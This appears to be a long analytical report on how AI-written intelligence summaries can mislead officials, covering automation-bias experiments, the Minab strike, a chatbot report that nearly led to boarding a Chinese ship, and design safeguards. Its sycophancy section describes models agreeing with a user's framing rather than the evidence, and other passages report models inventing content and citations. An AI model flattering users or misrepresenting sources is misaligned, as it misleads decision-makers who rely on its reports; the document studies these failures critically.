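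Models have improved greatly since then, but the two obstacles that Balakrishnan and colleagues identified do not come only from weak models. The first is that crises are rare and the records of them are incomplete. The second is that much depends on individuals who may act on impulse or conceal their plans. The lower scores for political signals in the 2026 war are consistent with the second obstacle.

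When real changes are rare, most alerts can also be false. Suppose the rival changes course in 1 week out of 100, and a tool flags 90 per cent of those weeks but also 5 per cent of the others. In 1,000 weeks it would raise about 9 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alerts would be right. The tool could still be useful if each alert led an analyst to reread an old assessment, but it could be dangerous if alerts went straight to a minister as warnings. The joint report similarly recommends treating such output as data for analysts rather than as finished intelligence.

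### A correction that did not reach its users

Noticing a change doesn't help if the people relying on the old record never learn of it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American airstrike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children. The case concerns targeting records, and the published accounts do not attribute the error to a summary.

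The school had once been part of a compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures from 2016 showed a fence and a separate entrance that were not in a 2013 image, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The military then used the old information to draw up the strike coordinates, according to a CNN report carried in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

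AI's role in the Minab school strike is still in dispute. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon used its Maven system to identify priority targets. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people for the strike (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site because military records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that some staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Both accounts could be true, since software can pass on an error that people left in a database. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarized the Bloomberg investigation.

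A summary tool that searched only the target database would have repeated the old description. One that also searched the 2019 notes might have shown them alongside it. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want to link the systems and add automatic checks against public maps. But if CNN's three sources are right, better links would not have been enough. They said the targeting platform already contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency".

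## Do analysts and leaders catch the errors?

A person could still catch the errors described so far before a government acts on them. An analyst could compare a summary with the intercept behind it, and a minister could ask whether any agency disagreed. Both have to decide how far to trust the tool, and people err by trusting such tools either too much or too little.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers call it an error of commission when an official sends ships to sea because a summary wrongly reported a blockade, and an error of omission when an official doesn't look for a dissent because the summary left it out. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgment.

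Both faults have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile crews killed three people, partly because an automated aid made an error and the crews were used to relying on its settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

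### Advice about an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice from an AI or a human analyst. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of a plane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

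People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. These rates measure how often people took advice, so they don't show how often bad advice misled them. The most experienced people took advice less often than the beginners, whom the study describes as averse to AI.

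People with more AI background may have used the advice better. Among those who did badly during practice, the share of answer changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. But few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey:

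| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Right advice "rejected", as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less easily misled, and they took advice nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. This suggests military training may help, but the experiment can't show that training caused the difference. The estimated chances account for differences in skill and knowledge of AI, but the civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

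The figures for rejected advice look less reliable. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. They say they limited the count to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the 516 cadet rounds are about as many as one would expect if they had included all the easier rounds with AI advice. Many of the "rejections" may therefore be rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right.

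The experiment also did not cover errors of omission, which matter more for summaries. A participant could see the wing that contradicted the advice, but someone reading an AI summary can't see a dissent it omits.

Readers may also check better tools less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Suppose a tool makes errors in 10 of every 100 summaries and readers catch half, so 5 get through. If a newer version makes only 4 errors but readers catch one in ten, an average of 3.6 get through. Fewer errors get through overall, but each error the tool makes is more likely to reach a minister.

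### An experiment with intelligence work

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested a task much closer to an analyst's job. They gave 30 people 50 news articles and asked them to assess the poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The articles included conflicting accounts from Western governments, which said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, and from Syria, Russia and Iran, which said a conventional bomb had hit a rebel store of it. About a third of the articles were irrelevant to the attack.

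The researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without an AI tool that searched, summarized and tagged the articles. Under time pressure, those with the tool produced better assessments. Their probability estimates were closer to experts' estimates. They were no more confident in their sources, which is encouraging because a tool that raised confidence more than accuracy would be dangerous.

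However, the study had only 30 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate rise in confidence. It also tested the whole tool rather than the summaries alone, and it did not test whether people would notice errors planted in the summaries. The researchers, one of whom worked for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, acknowledge that AI has limits when information is ambiguous or contradictory. They also report that in trials with other settings, the summaries included too much background from the model's training data.

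Senior officers may be less wary of AI in intelligence work than in weapons. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, asking them to rate their trust in randomly varied descriptions of military AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was about 0.07 higher for intelligence collection than for strikes. The survey measured attitudes towards AI in a fictional war, not whether officers caught mistakes. But if the same attitude extends to AI summaries, officers could be less careful with them than with AI used for strikes, even though summaries influence whether they think a strike is necessary.

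### Do readers open the sources?

The best evidence would be counts of how often officials open the reports behind an AI summary, but these seem scarce. Nitzl and colleagues required participants to cite at least one source for each answer, so their experiment can't show how many would have looked at the sources without being asked.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment on a related task, in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Checking an intelligence summary can take far more work than correcting a label, especially if the source is long, in another language or on a system the reader is not allowed to use.

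Readers skipped sources long before AI, as some apparently did with the full text of the 2002 Iraq estimate. A link to the source would have saved those readers some searching, but they would still have had to read it.

Experienced professionals don't always catch the errors either. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites a study of only ten professional threat hunters, who look for intruders in computer networks. They judged deliberately deceptive content to be genuine. The review also reports that cyber analysts with little experience of language models said they didn't use them mainly because the models invent content and their output is hard to verify.

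### Fluent and confident wording

Clumsy writing can prompt readers to check a claim, but language models rarely write clumsily. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible. It cites a review of about 60 studies on people's tendency to accept AI advice without adequate checking. Pfaff warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative, and may then spread a false sense of understanding when they share their work.

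There is less evidence about summaries specifically. The experiment with 100 successive rewrites is worrying because it found that readers' trust can rise as a text becomes less faithful. But *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that researchers still lack systematic evidence on how readers judge academic summaries written by models. Intelligence officers might be less easily swayed, because they learn to distinguish a confident tone from a stated confidence level.

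Adding an explanation won't necessarily help. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The most effective design features made users think critically about the output and verify it independently, which a minister with five minutes to read would struggle to do.

### When the answer agrees with the question

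Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. One likely cause is training on human ratings, since people may give higher ratings to answers that support their views. Sycophancy differs from following a one-sided instruction. If a commander asks for a list of signs of a blockade, a model that lists them is doing what he asked. The model is being sycophantic if he asks, "They're preparing a blockade, aren't they?" and it says yes because his wording suggests he believes it, rather than because the reports support it.

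This would matter less if leaders discounted the agreement. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a blockade, and the model agrees with her in 90 per cent of cases where she is right and 80 per cent where she is wrong. By Bayes' rule, its agreement should raise her estimate only to about 63 per cent. If she instead treats it as an independent analyst who would agree in only 30 per cent of cases where she is wrong, her estimate will rise to 82 per cent, even though the reports are the same.

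Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI could amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". This is an opinion article in TIME, but the warning fits her historical research, in which leaders trusted their own impressions and often ignored their experts. A chat tool could make this tendency worse, because leaders can question it alone and stop as soon as an answer satisfies them.

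Research on ordinary users offers some support for her view. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites a study in which search tools built on language models amplified people's existing biases more than traditional web searches did. Even a tool that presented opposing views did little to reduce the effect. Part of the effect may have come from the questions people typed rather than from sycophancy, and the study did not involve leaders in a crisis.

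Buying a more capable model may not solve the problem. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to reach the right conclusion from its resistance to influences other than the evidence. The paper, which is about data analysis, warns that benchmarks mostly measure ability, so a buyer who relies on them could choose a model that is more easily swayed. An agency could test a model by asking it about the same reports in neutral, hawkish and dovish wording and comparing the answers.

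An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, is more hopeful about a president's AI adviser. It argues that AI would surely have improved the intelligence in the Cuban missile crisis and might have predicted Soviet actions better. The first claim is plausible for questions such as the number of Soviet troops in Cuba, which the CIA vastly underestimated. The second is more doubtful, because the analysts' main difficulty was judging how much risk Khrushchev would accept, and a president who was sure of the answer could have worded his question to the AI to reflect that certainty.

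### A blockade of Taiwan

In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) explored what might happen when a group of advisers uses AI. They brought together experts on technology and the region for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to discuss an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. In the scenario, the group had an AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain their likely consequences.

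The experts immediately wanted to know how the AI system worked and why it made its recommendations, and they wanted to compare these with the views of the people in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could slow decisions as well as speed them up, because leaders would have to interpret and authenticate more material and consider whether the rival was using AI. In the scenario, a false video showed Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, and even a quick debunking might have come too late to calm the American public.

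A government that takes longer to decide could lose the initiative, but the delay could also give someone time to open a source report. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought AI might counter groupthink, the pressure within a group to agree, if leaders used it to challenge their preferred plan. They thought it could also make groupthink worse. One expert compared having an AI system in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, since an analyst might hesitate to contradict either one.

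The exercise can identify possible problems but can't show how common they would be. The assistant was imaginary, and no comparison group did the exercise without it. People invited to discuss AI are also more likely than a tired official to ask how it works. By 2026 many officials used such tools every day, and familiarity may have made them less curious.

### Political pressure

Sometimes an analyst notices an error and keeps quiet. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that American intelligence officers are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs. If she is right, an analyst who sees that a summary exaggerates a threat the president has been warning about may decide not to correct it.

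An AI draft might help such an analyst resist. A model has no career to protect, so its first draft could include an unwelcome explanation that a frightened person would leave out. The analyst could then present that explanation as the tool's output rather than as a personal challenge to the leader. If the agency kept the draft, investigators could later see who had removed the explanation.

The draft could just as easily hide the pressure. Officials could reword a request until they got the answer they wanted, then present it as the neutral product of a machine. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of producing a suitable draft, five independent attempts would have a 67 per cent chance of producing at least one. Readers who saw only the chosen draft would not know about the others.

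Who controls the tool also matters. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect a system to reflect its developers' assumptions and to give more influence to the agency that owns it, probably one with a large budget, such as the Defense Department. Political appointees could also pressure the people who choose the model or write its standing instructions. A single change to the model or its instructions could affect thousands of summaries, whereas pressure on analysts has to succeed with each analyst.

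No public experiment seems to show which effect is stronger. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from a US Air Force intelligence unit, asks how to verify that a model's work is objective, politically independent and traceable to its sources. Traceability is the easiest to check, but a summary could cite a genuine report for every sentence and still leave out every report the president would dislike.

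## Can a wrong summary bring on a clash?

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report linked its cargo to nuclear weapons. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and officials discovered this only just before the operation. Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode on CNN on 18 September. It is the only publicly reported case in which an AI-written intelligence report came close to causing a clash between major powers.

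### The Chinese ship

According to Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, the episode began with intelligence about the ship's cargo list from Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii. A Special Operations Command analyst gave this intelligence to a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages, and concluded that the ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme.

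The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, adds that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. Officers therefore had less reason to doubt it than if they had read the same analysis in a chat window.

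Military planes took off, and armed personnel got ready to board. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and learned that AI had helped produce it. They found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

This account rests entirely on sources CNN does not name. Four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said planes were in the air, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

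CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the cargo posed any threat. It did not identify the chatbot, and could not establish whether it was commercial or built for the government. The published accounts do not explain how the mistake arose. The chatbot may have misread an entry in the manifest, matched it with the wrong item in a public source, or made the material up. Its answer may also have included a caveat that the second use of AI removed. The analyst may have asked a leading question.

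An official inquiry could settle much of this if the command kept the chat records. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on the committees that oversee intelligence and defence, have requested an inquiry. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), their letter asks that inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, have unrestricted access to examine the ship incident and the strike on the school in Minab. They also want more of the findings made public. They wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination", which is more cautious than most of the headlines.

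Even the news articles about the incident changed its details. In CNN's account, the chatbot misidentified the cargo and officials discovered the error. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, attributes the remark about almost starting a war to CNN's "sources", in the plural. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. This last change matters most because it would mean the person who used the chatbot also caught the problem.

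### From cargo to intentions

The chatbot was wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo, which someone could have checked by opening a container. But an official who reads during a war with Iran that the ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme will also draw conclusions about what China wants. The published accounts do not specify whose programme it was, though Iran is the obvious guess.

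To infer a hostile Chinese policy from the cargo, the official has to assume that the shipper knew what the parts were for, that the Chinese government knew about the shipment, and that it approved. A company evading export controls could have sent the same cargo without Beijing's knowledge. As Jervis argued, governments tend to see their rivals as more united than they are, so a reader could easily make all three assumptions without noticing. Even an accurate report about the cargo could therefore lead the official to misread China.

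The incident is better evidence that a false AI report can prompt military forces to move than that AI summaries misstate a rival's intentions. Mirror-imaging, a country label or an outdated assessment might have contributed, since an official who already believed that China was arming Iran would have found the report easier to accept, but nothing published shows that any of them did.

The claim that the summary almost started a war is also weaker than the claim that it almost led to a boarding. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the two dozen American crew members for nearly two weeks, but the two governments resolved the dispute without fighting. A mistaken boarding in 2026 might have ended similarly, or the boarding party and the crew might have exchanged fire, with American forces already at war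 nearby.

### Provoking a rival or inviting an attack

Jervis's 1976 book describes two opposite ways in which misreading an adversary can lead a government into war. In his deterrence model, war comes when an aggressive state decides that its opponents are too weak or too timid to resist. The standard example is Hitler, who concluded from the concessions Britain and France made at Munich in 1938 that the two countries would not fight. On this view, a government keeps the peace by being firm, even over small issues, because each concession encourages the aggressor to demand more.

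In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but neither can be sure that the other does. One builds warships to protect itself. The other sees a threat and builds more, and the first takes this as proof of hostility. Accounts of how the First World War began often follow this pattern. In this model, a government keeps the peace by reassuring its rival, and firmness makes the danger worse.

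Jervis argued that people who prefer one model to the other usually disagree about what a particular rival wants, rather than about how states behave in general. The right policy depends on the rival:

| | The rival mainly wants security | The rival wants to expand |
|---|---|---|
| **The government believes it wants security** | Reassurance can calm both sides | Concessions can invite an attack |
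| **The government believes it wants to expand** | Threats can provoke the rival and start a spiral | Firmness can deter the rival |

Real rivals often don't fit neatly into either column. A government may be both frightened and ambitious, or its ministers may disagree. A summary that keeps the competing explanations helps leaders see the case for a mixed policy, such as guarding the strait while offering talks, whereas simply calling the rival "expansionist" suggests only firmness.

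Governments also find it harder to discover that they have been too suspicious of a rival than that they have been too trusting. An attack by a rival they trusted exposes the mistake, though too late. But if they wrongly suspect a rival and threaten it, its alarmed reaction looks like confirmation. An AI summary that exaggerates a rival's hostility could therefore provoke behaviour that makes the summary seem accurate.

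### When a misreading changes nothing

Many misreadings have no effect on what a government does. The political scientist Arthur Stein made this argument in *When Misperception Matters* (1982), using games in which two states each choose between two actions. Sometimes a state has a dominant strategy, an action that is best for it whatever its rival does. The state will then choose that action whether or not it reads its rival correctly. A misreading changes the outcome only if the state would have acted differently had it read its rival correctly.

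Suppose the government in the strait dispute would keep its patrols at sea anyway to protect merchant ships from pirates. A summary that wrongly predicts a blockade would worry officials more, but the patrols would stay where they were. Stein also showed that misperception can lead to cooperation as well as conflict. For example, if officials overestimated the rival's willingness to fight, they might accept a compromise they would otherwise refuse.

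The case of the Chinese ship passes Stein's test. Officials called off the boarding when they discovered the error, so the decision to board evidently depended on the false report. They may have had other reasons to suspect the ship, but those were not enough for them to go ahead.

Stein's games leave out some of the harm a misreading can do. Governments rarely have only two options, and an official who would have sent the patrols anyway might send them with looser orders on when to fire. A false judgment that changes nothing today can also stay on file and influence a decision next year.

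### One report counted twice

A worked example shows how a small fault in a summary can change a decision. Suppose the government must decide whether to send its fleet to blockade the rival's ports before the rival can attack. If no attack is coming, the blockade does 60 units of harm. If one is coming, the blockade prevents 90 units. Where *p* is the chance of an attack, the government should act when:

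> 90 × *p* > 60 × (1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above 60/150, or 40 per cent.

Suppose officials put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. They then receive an intercept that is three times as likely if an attack is coming as if none is. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance, so the government should wait. Now suppose the model receives both the intercept and last week's summary of it, and presents them as two independent reports. Officials multiply the odds by three twice, get 9 to 9, or a 50 per cent chance, and send the fleet.

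The rival has done nothing new. At the true chance of 25 per cent, the blockade causes, on average, 22.5 units more harm than it prevents.

An omission can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose that officials begin at 30 per cent, or odds of 3 to 7, and that the source reports include a warning that is four times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not. The warning should raise the odds to 12 to 7, a chance of about 63 per cent. If the summary leaves it out, officials stay at 30 per cent and wait, although acting would, on average, have prevented about 35 units more harm than it caused.

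| Summary | Starting chance | Chance after reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents one report once | 10% | 25% | Wait |
| Presents the same report as two | 10% | 50% | Act |
| Includes the warning | 30% | 63% | Act |
| Omits the warning | 30% | 30% | Wait |

The numbers are invented, and officials rarely reason with such exact ones, but they illustrate when Stein's condition holds. With these costs, the duplicated report changes the decision only if officials initially put the chance of attack between about 7 and 18 per cent. Below that range, even two reports would not make them act, and above it, one would be enough. The omitted warning changes the decision over a wider range, from about 14 to 40 per cent. Errors in summaries are therefore most dangerous when a government is close to changing its mind.

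If the rival had nuclear weapons and a needless blockade did 120 units of harm instead of 60, the threshold would rise to 57 per cent, and the duplicated report would no longer justify sending the fleet. Smaller steps need less evidence. If putting crews on alert does 5 units of harm when it is needless and prevents 20 when it is needed, the threshold is only 20 per cent, and a single report that raises the chance to 25 per cent justifies the alert. But the rival may be able to see the alert and would then have to decide what it means.

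The ship incident was a false alarm, but it does not show that AI summaries cause more false alarms than missed warnings. When clinicians reviewed AI chart summaries, they found far more omissions than invented details. A missed warning also leaves no cancelled operation for a journalist to hear about, so the public record would be skewed towards false alarms even if missed warnings were more common.

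### Two governments with the same fear

Suppose both governments use AI summaries. The first government has counted a report twice, believes the chance of attack is 50 per cent, and sends its fleet. The second government receives an accurate and frightening summary of reports that the fleet has left, so it moves its aircraft to scattered airfields, where they would be harder to destroy. The first government then reads in its own AI summary that the rival is dispersing its aircraft.

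A careful analyst in the first government would ask how likely the dispersal would have been if the rival had no plan to attack. With a hostile fleet on its way, the rival would almost certainly have dispersed its aircraft anyway. The dispersal might be only 1.2 times as likely with a plan to attack as without one, which would raise the estimated chance of an attack from the correct 25 per cent to about 29. But if the summary leaves out the fleet's departure, the dispersal looks unprovoked. Officials might then treat it as three times as likely with a plan to attack as without one, and raise their estimate from the mistaken 50 per cent to 75.

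The second government could make the same mistake. Its summaries might describe the other side's fleet without mentioning what its own forces had done in the days before. Each government would then see its rival's precautions as evidence of aggression and take further precautions of its own.

At some point one side might strike first because it believed the other was about to. The estimate of 75 per cent would then be closer to the truth than when officials made it, but only because their own actions had changed the rival's plans. Investigators might even credit the original summary with early warning.

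Governments have frightened each other in this way without AI, and the KGB's RYAN programme may have created a partly similar loop inside the Soviet system. AI tools could speed up the spiral by showing leaders each new move within minutes. They could also make the two sides' errors more alike if both relied on similar models. But a tool could slow the spiral if it listed both sides' moves in a single timeline, because readers could see that the aircraft moved after the fleet did.

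No public case shows two governments' AI summaries confirming each other's fears. In the ship incident, the only known error was American, and the published accounts do not mention any Chinese response at the time. The argument for a two-sided spiral therefore rests on Jervis's theory and on the kinds of omission researchers have measured in civilian summaries.

Someone could also try to start such a spiral deliberately. A month before CNN's story, Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reported a special operations leader's warning about that kind of danger. A forged message could have the same effect as the duplicated report in the example, and a summary that omitted its doubtful origin would make that more likely. In the known accounts of the Chinese ship, however, nobody had to deceive the chatbot.

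### What usually stops a false report

A false report normally has to get past several people before a government acts on it. Another agency may have a source that contradicts it. A specialist may know that the part it names has no use in a weapon. The commander can ask how the analyst knows, and a lawyer can ask what legal right the navy has to board the ship. Crews at the scene may see something that does not fit the report.

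These checks catch far more errors when they are independent. If three reviewers would each catch 80 per cent of false reports, and each used different evidence, only 0.8 per cent would get past all three. If all three read only the same AI-written report, whatever misled the first would probably mislead the others, and as many as 20 per cent could get through. In the ship incident, the check that worked was examining the intelligence behind the report.

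Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Feng that intelligence services need to keep their traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. The advice is sound, but the ship report could have seemed to follow it already, because the chatbot had drawn on both public information and signals intelligence. A reader might have taken this to mean that the two kinds of source agreed. Whether they did depends on what each contained. If the intercepts only confirmed the ship's route, for instance, they provided no further evidence about its cargo.

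A unit that receives a report may also not know how the sender checked it. According to The Jerusalem Post, several American officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards. An officer might reasonably assume that a report in the standard format has gone through the standard checks.

Even good checks can come too late. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down one of the navy's own jets in an accident that did not involve AI. The carrier group's staff got their first sign that something was seriously wrong when their lawyer noticed friendly markings on what someone had identified as an enemy missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Houthi forces in Yemen had fired dozens of missiles at the navy in the months before, so the crew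 had good reason to expect another one.

Officials have far more time to assess a cargo ship than an approaching missile, yet they examined the evidence about the Chinese ship only when the boarding was imminent. Preparations can discourage a late check, because once planes are in the air, an officer with doubts has to interrupt an operation to raise them, and may assume that someone more senior has already looked into the matter. The officials in this case did interrupt the operation, but a government can't always rely on that.

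Governments can also check with each other. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Feng that China and the United States need ways to stop technical failures from turning into security crises. Shen said neither side would have to share its algorithms or military models. The article quotes Chinese analysts but no government official, so it does not show that Beijing has offered such an arrangement.

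In 1993, long before chatbots, American intelligence wrongly reported that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The dispute kept the ship from its ports for weeks and angered China. It ended when inspectors searched the cargo in Saudi Arabia, with China's agreement, and found none of the chemicals. An agreed inspection is more informative than a question. Asking China about the cargo might not have settled much, because China would probably have denied the accusation whether or not it was true. The question could also have warned a smuggler.

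## What can be built into the tool?

Developers can make the summary tool run some of the checks that stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. The checks would then happen before any planes took off. Researchers have tested most of these checks on news, web research or medicine, so the results are better evidence of how each one fails than of how often it would fail with secret reports.

### Quoting instead of rewriting

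A tool that copies key sentences can't turn "might" into "is", or a supply officer into "the navy". McMahon, an American intelligence analyst, asks for this kind of fidelity in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), which he wrote at Harvard. In his example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy drive through red lights and the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should list those acts, quoting the report's exact words, rather than just say that the suspect drove "evasively". The same rule would keep out country labels that no source used.

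Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three systems that search the web and write cited reports. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8 per cent of the snippets copied from single pages were faulty, compared with 62 per cent of the sentences in summaries of several pages. The comparison favours copying, because a summary sentence could be marked faulty for lacking a citation, while a snippet failed only if copying had removed context it needed. Another system, MS-Agent, rewrote one page at a time and got only 0.9 per cent of sentences wrong, so combining documents may cause more errors than rewriting them.

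When the researchers gave AI-Q's final writer the snippets instead of the rewritten notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent. With only 50 questions, a gain of that size could be due to chance.

Quoting doesn't help the tool choose what to include, as the example of the two fuel ships showed. A sensible rule would be to quote a judgment together with the assessment of its source, even when that doubles the length.

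### Links and automatic checks

Linking every claim in a summary to a source passage is meant to expose invented claims and lost attribution. Software can also use these links to run the claim-by-claim check described earlier, by fetching each cited passage and using a second model to test whether the passage supports the claim.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on web reports by 14 models. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right subject. But the pages supported only 39 per cent of the cited claims by GPT-5 Mini, the weakest of these models, and 77 per cent of those by Claude Opus 4.5, the best. A reader who checks only that a linked page is on the right subject would miss most of these errors.

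Raising the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 to 150 made citations less reliable. The supported share fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. An agency that gives a model every report on a rival may therefore get less reliable citations than one that selects a few.

Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark with citation accuracy between 78 and 94 per cent, and another in which the best system reached 65 per cent for citation quality. The benchmarks differ in their questions and in what counts as support. Onweller and colleagues, for instance, counted a claim as unsupported whenever the checking model was uncertain. Because of these differences, an agency would need to measure citation accuracy on its own reports.

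The checker also makes mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues' checker agreed with the human verdict on 76 per cent of 50 sentences. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test set by RAND, an American research institute. Models sorted claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness, which separated problems such as partial inaccuracy, unsupported assertion and conflicting opinion, and were right 48 to 54 per cent of the time. Choosing only between "supported" and "unsupported" is easier, but it would hide distinctions that matter when judging intentions.

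An imperfect checker can raise more false flags than correct ones. Suppose a batch of summaries contains 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported. A checker that catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags a tenth of the 90 supported claims raises 17 flags, 9 of them false. An analyst can look into 17 claims, but may stop doing so after a week in which about half the flags are wrong.

Even a perfect checker would miss an omitted dissent or an error in a cited source. The link may also lead to notes written by another part of the system instead of a source, as it did in some of MS-Agent's reports. In the case of the Chinese ship, a check against the cargo list might have caught the error if the chatbot had misread the list, but not if the list was wrong.

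### Copying confidence levels and dissents

Belem and colleagues found that telling a model to preserve certainty helps only somewhat, and that the errors can build up with repeated paraphrasing. In their radiology test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five.

A safer design stores the likelihood term, the confidence level and any dissent in separate fields that the model can't edit. Ordinary software then copies those fields into the summary. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, a Cipher Brief essay by people who build intelligence programmes, proposes something similar. Analysts would record their judgments about sources and evidence as structured data that stays attached to the assessment. The writers acknowledge that they have yet to demonstrate the approach over a long period.

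Copying the exact term also avoids relying on a model's interpretation of it. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions of likelihood, and compared the results with human ratings pooled from 20 studies. The models put the expressions in the right order and mostly stayed close to the human figures. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models rated at about 51 on average and people rated at about 37. Most models also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people did. An agency could put its official scale in the prompt, but this study did not test whether that works.

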